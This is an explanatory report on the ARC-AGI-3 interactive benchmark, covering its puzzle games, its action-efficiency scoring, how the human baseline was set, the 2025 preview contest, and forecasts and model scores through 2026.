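# Predictions of when AI agents would match humans on ARC-AGI-3

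## How ARC-AGI-3 works and what counts as human performance

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions, on 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, previewed the test in July 2025 and launched it in March 2026. The leading AI models scored below 1% at launch. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one official setup and 62.7% in another. Whether a forecast that AI would "match humans" on this test has come true depends on which humans the Foundation uses for comparison and how it scores the games.

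ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series that Chollet began in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. AI systems made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering, improved substantially on earlier results. Both of these tests give the solver all the evidence at the start, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to gather it.

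### One turn of a game

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and picks an action. The game returns a new grid, or a short sequence of grids if something slides across the screen. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Each game (the Foundation calls them environments) uses some or all of the same controls: up to five keys, an undo, and selecting a single cell by its coordinates. No text explains what the keys do or how to win.

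*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a public game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player must cover all the yellow targets. A new player can learn these rules only by moving the pieces. Level 3 adds a horizontal mirror line that the player can move and pieces that the player can select. In most games, the first level is a tutorial, sometimes easy enough to finish by pressing random keys, and later levels combine new mechanics with the old ones. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games, and catalogued 320 mechanisms that a player needs to finish them, about 13 per game. The players recognised a mechanism before it first took effect in only 4% of cases.

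The Foundation wants the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and the mirror game requires all four. Players explore by pressing keys to see what moves, and model the game by working out the reflection rule. They set a goal by guessing, without being told, that the yellow cells are targets. They plan by finding a sequence of moves that covers those cells, and changing it when it fails. To avoid testing other knowledge, the designers barred letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful movement.

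A language model needs software, called a harness, to play the games. The harness passes in the frames, holds whatever memory the model has and sends back the chosen action. The Foundation kept its own harness simple. As Han and colleagues describe it, the harness turned each frame into a grid of text, listed the available actions and dropped the oldest turns once the history passed 175,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Its five-sentence prompt gave winning as the goal but left out that moves were counted. Other harnesses store every frame or let the model write code, and after the launch people disputed how much of that help is fair.

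Only actions that affect the game count towards the score, not reasoning or tool calls, so a model may deliberate for an hour over one key press. Restarting a level counts as a move, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which the Foundation deliberately made easier. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves 55 fully private games for its prize competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, and the Foundation suspected that the public puzzles had helped prepare models for the private ones. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the correct numbering of ARC's colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not supplied it. The Foundation therefore keeps public-set results off its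 official leaderboard. To show that a high public score proves little, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### From moves to a score

The official score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". Every level has a human baseline, h, the number of actions a reference player needed on first sight. An agent that finishes the level in a actions gets

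level score: S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and an agent that does not finish gets zero. Matching the baseline earns 100%, and taking twice as many actions earns 25%.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. For a game of n levels of which the agent finishes the first k,

game score: E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

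The first term is a ceiling. It stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by racing through easy ones. The total is the plain average over all N games in a set:

total score: T = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N

Suppose a game has five levels and an agent gets through three of them. (Real games are longer; the public ones have six to ten levels.)

| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
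|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 2.25 |

The game score is 2.25 / 15, or 15%, so the ceiling of 6 / 15, or 40%, does not affect it. An agent that finished all five levels with 1.5 times the baseline actions would score (1 / 1.5)², or 44%, on each level and for the game as a whole. An agent that matched the baseline on three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. The two scores are close, even though only the first agent finished the game.

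In official runs, the Foundation also stops an agent once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level, because testing a model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since the squaring in the scoring formula leaves little credit for a level that takes so many actions. That is true of the level itself, but a stopped agent also never reaches the later levels, which carry more weight. When Han and colleagues relaxed the action and time limits together in one of their setups, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose modestly, from 47.32 to 51.66.

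### What changed in April 2026

The level formula above differs from the one in the Foundation's paper. The version dated 20 April gives min(1.15, h / a)², which squares the 1.15 as well and would allow 132% on a level. This is a mistake, as the accompanying text correctly puts the maximum at 115%. ARC Prize (2026), in the release notes for its scoring code, lists a rise in the level cap from 100% to 115%. Han and colleagues and *OPINE-World* (2026), another paper on an agent for these games, both give the official scorer with the cap applied after squaring.

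The error matters only near the top of the scale. In the same five-level game, an agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game under the real rule. Under the printed formula, it could use 68% more. In either case, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* goes too far in describing a score of 100% as proof that the AI equalled or beat the baseline on every level, because using fewer actions than the baseline on some levels can make up for using more on another.

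The baseline also changed after launch. It originally came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and level scores were capped at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median player, raised the cap and introduced new versions of fifteen games, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The square and the level weights had entered the scoring code only on 9 March.

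ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the median for a level using only the players who completed it. If their number is even, the slower of the middle two sets the baseline, so the baseline comes from the third-best player whether four or five people finished. If only two or three finished, the median player is still the second-best, so the new rule made no difference. This applies to the last levels of five public games.

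ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route, and the baseline was so tight that this bad luck could dominate a player's score. Second, the old cap kept players below 100% even if they beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point, but a looser baseline adds more to a strong agent's score. If every baseline rose by 10%, each uncapped level score would grow by 21%. A model at 0.4% would rise to about 0.5%, and one at 60% would rise to about 73%.

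### Who the humans were

The human baseline comes from sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. The Foundation recruited members of the public, without selecting them for any skill, and gave them 90 minutes with a series of games they had never seen. Each received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. They got through about nine games in a session. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, with a median attempt length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize gives the number of participants as 458.

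About ten people tried each game. A game qualified if at least two of them independently finished every level, and otherwise it went back to its developer. The Foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this test. The claim is true, but the selection rule guarantees it, and it is very little evidence of how well a typical person does.

A typical person often fails to finish a game. The table of results that ARC Prize released for the public games shows 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, while two of 14 finished bp35. A completion rate is not a score, because a player who gets stuck late still earns partial credit. For the five public games with exactly ten plays each, the table shows how far every player got. The highest average score those players could have earned, assuming nobody lost points for slow play, is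 100% on r11l, 74% on ar25, 71% on vc33, 46% on ft09 and 44% on ka59, or 67% over the five games.

Players who finish a game also lose points if they take more actions than the official baseline. In a study by Liu and colleagues, 64 paid participants finished 144 games in 136,876 actions, or about 950 per game. The official baselines for the public games total 17,135 actions, or about 685 per game. Someone who finished every level at that ratio would score a little over 50%. This is a rough estimate, because Liu and colleagues asked players to put talking ahead of speed and the mix of games was uneven.

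momom2, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, estimated from the paper's charts that the average human would score somewhere between 40% and 80%. The completion figures make the lower half of that range more likely. On the private games, which the Foundation describes as significantly harder for people and AI alike, the average could be lower still.

### The dispute over the yardstick

momom2 had a longer list of complaints, beginning with the square, which in this view punishes performance below the human level for no reason and makes the score informative only close to that level. The Foundation's reason is that a linear score is too lenient: an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person would get half marks, and one that flails about would look nearly competent. It adapted the idea from Success weighted by Path Length, a measure of how directly a robot finds its way to a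 target. Both sides have a point. The square does blur the middle of the scale, as the 44% and 40% agents above show. At the bottom the score is less ambiguous than critics feared, and the cut-off is the reason. Under the April rules an agent that finished every level within its budget could not fall much below 4%, however wasteful its play. A score under 1% therefore means that the model left most of the levels unfinished.

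The choice of baseline is harder to defend in detail. momom2 objected that it is noisy, close to the optimal number of moves in some games and far from it in others. The Foundation answers that a median resists outliers and reflects what proficient people do, which is reasonable when eight people finish a level but much less so when only two do. The baseline is also biased in the other direction. The $5 bonus rewarded finishing, regardless of the number of moves, so players had little financial reason to save moves, and their counts may have been easier for an agent to beat.

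Critics also objected to the cap because it hides how far an agent exceeds people. The designers wanted it to limit the effect of exploits. If an agent found a two-move trick on a level with a baseline of 20 moves, the uncapped ratio of ten would dominate the game's score. Han and colleagues report total actions alongside RHAE to show what the cap hides.

momom2's most serious charge was that the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "below 1%" for AI amounts to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The Foundation selected games that people could finish. It rejected levels after the tutorial that random play could beat too easily, and it left out the sessions of participants who had rushed through games with little effort. Its defence is that the series exists to measure what people can learn and machines cannot, and a game that nobody finishes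 is no use for that. The accusation is too strong, since the Foundation published its selection rule along with the results. But the human 100% is a definition and the AI score is a measurement, and headlines that set the two side by side invited readers to imagine an average person acing the test. ARC Prize has since listed an outside panel that reviews its scoring method, made up of Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra.

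### What it takes to beat the test

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says an AI system beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency on games it is seeing for the first time, averaged across all 110 private games. Results on the public set therefore don't count. The usual test of a commercial model isn't enough either, because it covers only the 55 semi-private games.

The definition doesn't specify a score. Measured by RHAE, it would require 100%, because each game's score is capped at 100% and so can't make up for a lower score on another. In September 2026 the Foundation accepted a lower score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* credits the model with surpassing human parity in action efficiency, based on a run that scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

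## The 2025 preview and early expectations

Greg Kamradt, the ARC Prize Foundation's president, described ARC-AGI-3 at a developer conference in June 2025, nine months before the launch. He opened his talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI* (2025), by discussing AI models that play Pokémon. Google's Gemini had just finished the game, but Kamradt didn't think this proved much. Anthropic's Claude had spent three days stuck in one place, and its training data contained a lot about Pokémon, so its progress was poor evidence of learning during play.

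Kamradt argued that static puzzles leave the solver nothing to explore, and that a test of human-like intelligence had to be "interactive by design". Researchers had tested AI on Atari video games years earlier, but developers knew those games and could build their own understanding into the agents. The games also gave frequent rewards, which guided the agents, and researchers had no hidden games to test on. Kamradt wanted an AI to beat 100 games that neither it nor its developer had seen. He planned to launch about 120 games by the first quarter of 2026, after a small preview.

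### The preview games and the contest

The preview opened in July 2025 with three public games. In ls20, which the Foundation nicknamed Locksmith, the player steers a symbol around a map and has to change it to match a target before reaching the goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the levels become more complex. In the first, the player changes the symbol's shape. The second adds pick-ups that restore the player's limited supply of moves, and the third adds colour. By the eighth, the player can see only part of the map.

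The game ft09 is a logic puzzle in which the player clicks cells to make a grid satisfy patterns shown on the screen. Some patterns overlap, so fixing one can break another. In vc33, switches move white tiles between containers, and the player must bring coloured blocks level with matching marks on the wall.

Developers could practise on these games, but the Foundation ranked their agents on three hidden ones: sp80, lp85 and as66. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025), the contest opened on 18 July and submissions closed on 10 August. First prize was $5,000. Each agent had eight hours. An agent that used a commercial model could spend up to $1,000, and one that trained its own network got a single high-end graphics card. The Foundation received 12 submissions and ran eight of them on the hidden games.

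### How the leading agents played

The winner was StochasticGoose, which Dries Smit of the AI company Tufa Labs built around one narrow question: will this move change the screen? A game with clicking offers 4,096 cells to choose from, and most clicks do nothing, so an agent that can predict the useless ones saves a lot of moves. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* sets out the method:

1. A small convolutional network, a type of neural network that picks out local patterns in images, looks at the current frame. It estimates the probability that each key, and a click on each cell, will change the frame.
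2. The agent picks a move at random, favouring those with high probabilities. It chooses between the keys and a click first, and then chooses a cell if it needs one.
3. It records whether the frame changed. Its memory holds up to 200,000 different pairs of frame and move.
4. It trains the network on those records and repeats the process.

For one recorded move, the main part of the training error is

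prediction error: L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability of a change, and y is 1 if the frame changed and 0 if it didn't. The error is largest when the network is confident and wrong. Winning appears nowhere in this formula. The agent finishes a level when its random moves happen to hit the solution, and it then wipes both its memory and its network. It therefore carries nothing it has learned into the next level, although the games are designed to build on earlier levels.

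Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, took second place by building a map of the game in which each distinct frame is a point and each move links two points. The agent discards moves that leave the frame unchanged or lead it in a circle. After it finishes a level, it works back through the map and labels the frames with their distance from the finish. It uses these labels to retrain a small image network, which ranks possible moves on the way to the next goal. Unlike StochasticGoose, it learns from the levels it finishes, but it must first finish one by chance.

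*ARC-AGI-3* classes both agents as "informed search". They try as many possible moves as they can to find a winning combination, using what they have observed to avoid wasted effort. Neither forms an idea of what the game is about.

Rudakov and colleagues came third with an agent that explores without any learning. It divides the frame into blocks of colour, tries the blocks that look most like buttons first, and then heads for the nearest state with an untried move. A bug limited it to 12 hidden levels in the contest. With the bug fixed, it finished a median of 16 of the 25 hidden levels over five runs, and it completed all nine levels of as66 every time. It never got past level 2 of ls20, where the number of possible states grows too large for the agent to try everything and a player needs to understand the rules.

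### Language models and people on the same games

The results in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) look bad for agents that used language models:

| Agent | Method | Levels finished | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learned search | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph search | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It (Rudakov and colleagues) | Graph search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
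| GuidedRandomAgent | Rule-guided search | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play plus language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

Fluxonian used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Rudakov and colleagues point out that it did worse than random play, which finished six hidden levels with about the same number of moves. The difference was one level, based on a single run of Fluxonian. GPT-4.1 also lacked the long reasoning of OpenAI's o3, so the result was weak evidence about the best models of the time.

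The contest ranked agents by levels finished. The efficiency score in the last column, which compares agents' moves with people's, didn't affect the order. Fluxonian would have come second on efficiency. StochasticGoose finished 18 of 25 levels and would have scored over 70% if it had used as few moves as people did, but it scored 12.58%. Search was well ahead of language models on levels finished, but the gap was much smaller on efficiency, the measure that the Foundation planned to use at launch.

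People found the games fairly easy. More than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games in the first month, and ARC Prize reports that most beat the games. Some kept practising until they could finish in the fewest possible moves. ARC Prize didn't use these results as a baseline because the online players might have practised before logging in. Rudakov and colleagues give the early results as 100% for humans and 0% for frontier models. The 100% overstates what ARC Prize found, and the 0% is right for the contest's language-model agents only if it refers to whole games, since none of them finished one.

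### Why the preview scores don't carry over

A preview score of 12.58% can't be compared with a later score on RHAE, the official measure described above. The preview used provisional human data and only three hidden games, and it gave a game's levels equal weight. Tomas Engine, for example, scored 3.70%, which is what an agent would get for matching people on one level of the nine-level game as66 (a ninth of a game, averaged over three games). Under the launch rules, the first level counts for only 1/45 of a nine-level game, so matching people on that level alone would give 0.74%, averaged over the same three games.

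The games changed as well. In the preview, a level restarted when the player ran out of moves, but an agent could try again, up to about 96,000 moves per game. The Foundation concluded that some games were too easy to beat by brute force. For the full benchmark, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The launch rules also gave agents far fewer moves to learn a game. StochasticGoose made nearly 350 fruitless clicks on vc33 before it learned what it could click, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the game's first level takes fewer than five actions. The Foundation's later cut-off, at five times the human median, would have ended the attempt long before that point.

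### What people expected next

The contestants expected progress from better search and better vision. Rudakov and colleagues called it a "natural next step" to combine their map of states with a system that learns, like StochasticGoose. They thought the main obstacle was that the only feedback an agent gets is that it has finished a level.

For *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) wrote partial solutions to two of the public games by hand. About 80% of the code dealt with recognising what was on the screen, so Sawtell-Rickson suggested a reliable object detector as the next big step. ChatGPT could describe a frame of the game ls20 well and make sensible guesses about its objects, but after a single move it missed real changes and reported others that had not happened. This suggested that some of the models' failures came from poor perception rather than poor reasoning, and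 that better software around the model might fix them.

Mike Knoop, the Foundation's co-founder, argued in an interview on 18 July 2025 that a shortage of ideas was holding AI back more than a shortage of computing power, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025). He cited models that did very well on PhD-level tests but failed at tasks average people could do. By December he had narrowed the claim. He wrote for ARC Prize (2025) that the remaining accuracy gap on the older puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, and that only the efficiency gap still needed new science. He wrote of ARC-AGI-3, which was due in early 2026, "we think it will require new ideas!"

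That prediction is hard to test because Knoop didn't say what would count as a new idea. He considered reasoning models as important an invention as language models, so another advance of that size would presumably have qualified. It is less clear whether steady improvements to existing models would have. He also expected commercial AI systems to absorb the best general-purpose harness techniques, which would make it hard to tell whether the model or the software around it was responsible for a system's performance.

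Few forecasts before the launch gave a timeline for ARC-AGI-3 itself. Kamradt gave one in June 2025, when the host of his talk asked how long it would take AI to saturate the benchmark, meaning to reach the top of its scale. He laughed and answered, "I'm counting in years, I'm not counting decades." Taken literally, "years" means at least two, which would be mid-2027 at the earliest, or early 2028 if he was counting from the planned launch. But the reply was offhand, and he gave no probability.

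In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a month before the talk, Bouchard (2025) wrote of both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, "I have no idea how long it will take." Bouchard did predict that the deadline for at least one prominent forecast of imminent artificial general intelligence would pass first. Bouchard thought models had become only "somewhat better" over the previous two years and would probably improve by a similar amount over the next two.

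Forecasts of AGI are a poor substitute for forecasts of the benchmark. Kamradt said that an AI that could not learn these games faster than people was not AGI, but he didn't say that learning them faster would be enough to qualify. On his view, a forecast of AGI by 2030 implies that AI will beat ARC-AGI-3 by 2030, but that could happen in 2026 or in 2029.

### The precedent of ARC-AGI-2

The best guide to timing was progress on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on it, while the average person scored 60%. In July, a model from Elon Musk's xAI reached 16%. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, at one point saw a 6% chance of a score of 50% or more in 2025. By 5 December, the company Poetiq had reached 54% with software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%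 without such software.

NVARC, the team that won the Foundation's 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, scored only 24%, but its entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle, compared with about $30 for Poetiq's system. The competition limited computing power, so its results were a poor guide to what the most expensive systems could do.

A forecaster could reasonably have expected scores on ARC-AGI-3 to rise as quickly as they had on ARC-AGI-2. The best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from about 3% to 54% in under eight months, and the same pace from a March 2026 launch would have taken AI past 50% by about November. The main reason for doubt was that ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles may have helped the models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's technical report on the competition, calls this "knowledge-dependent overfitting", and ARC Prize couldn't say how much it had contributed. If it explained most of the rise,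 ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games would hold models back for much longer than if the models had mostly become better at reasoning.

Language models finished all three public preview games less than a year after the games were released. They did so before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, using harnesses built by research teams at Duke University and the company Symbolica.

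## From launch to August 2026: low scores, forecasts and the harness dispute

When ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March 2026, the Foundation left the Duke and Symbolica harnesses out of its official tests and ran the leading models with its own minimal harness. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%.

The 0.26% was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and accounts differ on whether it was the highest. The Decoder had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in front. According to Sherwood News' *The toughest AI benchmark just got a whole lot tougher*, GPT-5.4 led the leaderboard at 0.3%, with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tied for second. The table of launch scores in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* has a different leader again:

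| Model | Score at launch (The Decoder) | Score in the April paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The most likely reason for the increases is the more generous scoring introduced on 14 April. That change alone could have doubled Opus 4.6's score only if the baselines on the levels it finished rose by at least 41%. It can't explain GPT-5.4's drop, because raising the baselines or the cap can't lower a score. A new run or the new versions of some games could explain the drop.

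These differences mean little. In a seven-level game, the first level carries 1/28 of the weight. A model would score about 0.5% if it matched people on the first level in one of every seven such games and completed no other levels.

### What the models got wrong

The next models did no better. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring errors.

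The most common failure was to notice what a move did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never worked out that it had to use them together to match the picture.

The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. In ls20, the player changes a symbol to match a target. GPT-5.5 treated it as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

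A model could finish a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them. It scored 2.04% for the game.

ARC Prize thought the two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

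GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize analysed it in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. The official harness also discarded a model's hidden reasoning after every move. A model that loses most of its reasoning each turn might well keep reopening questions it had already settled, so some of the model's apparent weakness may have come from the test setup. OpenAI made a similar argument about its next model in July.

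### Forecasts while scores were below 2%

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the Foundation hired for ARC-AGI-3, made the most pessimistic forecast. Asked soon after the launch when AI would saturate the benchmark, Donkers was "quite bearish", according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Donkers argued that training on huge amounts of data teaches models to recombine what they have memorised, and said of AI learning a truly new game on the fly, "I don't see it happening." Donkers expected the winner to come from "a completely new paradigm" that probably would not use the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, or at least would not succeed because of it. Donkers was giving a personal view and no date, but the forecast is easier to check than Knoop's earlier remark about "new ideas" because Donkers specified which kind of system would fail.

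Chollet told Sherwood News that "you can't cram for the test" because every game is different. He said the Foundation would release a new benchmark every year and was already working on ARC-AGI-4 and ARC-AGI-5. He expected AGI around the early 2030s, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. That fits a yearly schedule, which would bring ARC-AGI-7 in 2030. Knoop was more cautious. In a launch-day interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), he planned yearly releases for the next two years if progress warranted them, without a fixed timetable.

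Neither founder said when AI would beat ARC-AGI-3. Their schedule doesn't imply a date either, because the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 before any model reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

Manifold's market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16% in early May. It resolves yes if the Foundation's own evaluation shows a model matching or beating the human baseline before the end of the year. Traders took that to mean a score of 100%, and several doubted that any model could get there in time. One put the chance below 1%. Others offered to bet against it at 66%, 60% and 35%, but these were the odds they wanted, not market prices. Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi appear to have had no questions on ARC-AGI-3 scores.

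One trader expected AI to complete essentially all the games by the end of 2026 but to receive an official score of only 4% to 25%, because of the penalty for extra moves.

A lower bar got much better odds. On 17 June, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave these chances for a score on the Foundation's verified leaderboard:

| First verified score of 50% | Probability on 17 June 2026 |
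|---|---|
| Before 1 July 2026 | 15% |
| Before 1 January 2027 | 52% |
| Before 1 July 2027 | 81% |
| Before 1 January 2028 | 87% |

The market had only 26 traders, and the first row suggests that they weren't watching it closely. The best verified score at the time was 1.5%, with two weeks to go. Still, even odds of a 50% score by the end of the year was a bold forecast from that starting point. The April scoring change also came midway through this market. Its creator was "pretty annoyed" but adopted the more generous rules, because the Foundation doesn't publish the hidden-game results needed to calculate scores under the old ones.

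In early May, traders in Manifold's market *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave OpenAI a 32% chance, Anthropic 26% and Google 23%. They argued about how the market should resolve if a lab's model passed 50% using someone else's harness. The creator leaned towards counting only fairly plain language models, to avoid turning the question into a race to submit a harness. One trader replied that nobody could objectively define "scaffolding", another word for a harness.

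### From 1.5% to 30% in two months

Verified scores on the semi-private games rose quickly from the start of June:

| Model | Developer | Date | Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | May 2026 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | About 1 June 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 30.2% |

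According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.8 treated the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 treated them as pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first verified frontier model to finish a whole game. It usually worked out the rules but failed when it had to combine them into a long plan.

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8% score "scandalously bad and scandalously good" because it was terrible compared with people's scores but about 20 times what GPT-5.5 had scored three months earlier. Alberto wrote that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if one extended the line on the chart "the way the AI guys like to do". Alberto also thought that reaching 50% now depended more on better scaffolding than on greater intelligence, and that AGI was still quite far off.

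Alberto's essay was wrong that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* used the Foundation's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind the average person, but by less than the essay implied.

Opus 5 then nearly quadrupled the record before the end of July. It finished five public games that no verified model had finished, four of them at or above the human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It wrote the games' rules as algebra, including equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do. ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning.

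Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, was less sure that the gain was general. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, but on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models, which scored about 20%. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles. Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on such puzzles without seeing the hidden games.

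Kamradt replied that the weak result could be a one-off, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it trailed far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Most plausibly, the model reasoned better and had also become more familiar with this sort of game, but nobody outside Anthropic could say how much each contributed. If practice on similar games did help, Chollet's remark about cramming was too strong.

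### Why the Foundation excluded tailored harnesses

The Foundation wanted the official leaderboard to measure models that nobody had prepared for the test. Knoop's precedent was the AI victories at games such as Go and Dota between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers had built much of the search and feedback by hand. Kamradt told Push to Talk that anything a company offered to all its customers behind its API, the commercial interface through which they use a model, was general enough to count, but that instructions or tools someone added in front of the API were not. He expected smarter models to need less and less of a harness.

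A commenter in the Hacker News thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* argued that there is no need to ban harnesses, because the hidden games should expose any that are overfitted. Hidden games do guard against a harness that contains solutions to particular public games, but one full of human advice about how to play this style of game could do well on them without making the model better at anything else. The Foundation wanted to exclude both kinds.

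Its evidence came from harnesses it had commissioned before the launch. Duke University's harness addressed memory, since a long game soon produces more frames than a model can read at once. The harness let the model write Python code to search its own history and retrieve only what it needed. Symbolica's harness, Arcgentica, used a coordinating model that did not interact with the game but assigned tasks to other agents, which reported back in short summaries.

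The commissioned researchers worked with three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The Foundation then tested their harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it, but on bp35 it scored 0% either way. The Foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

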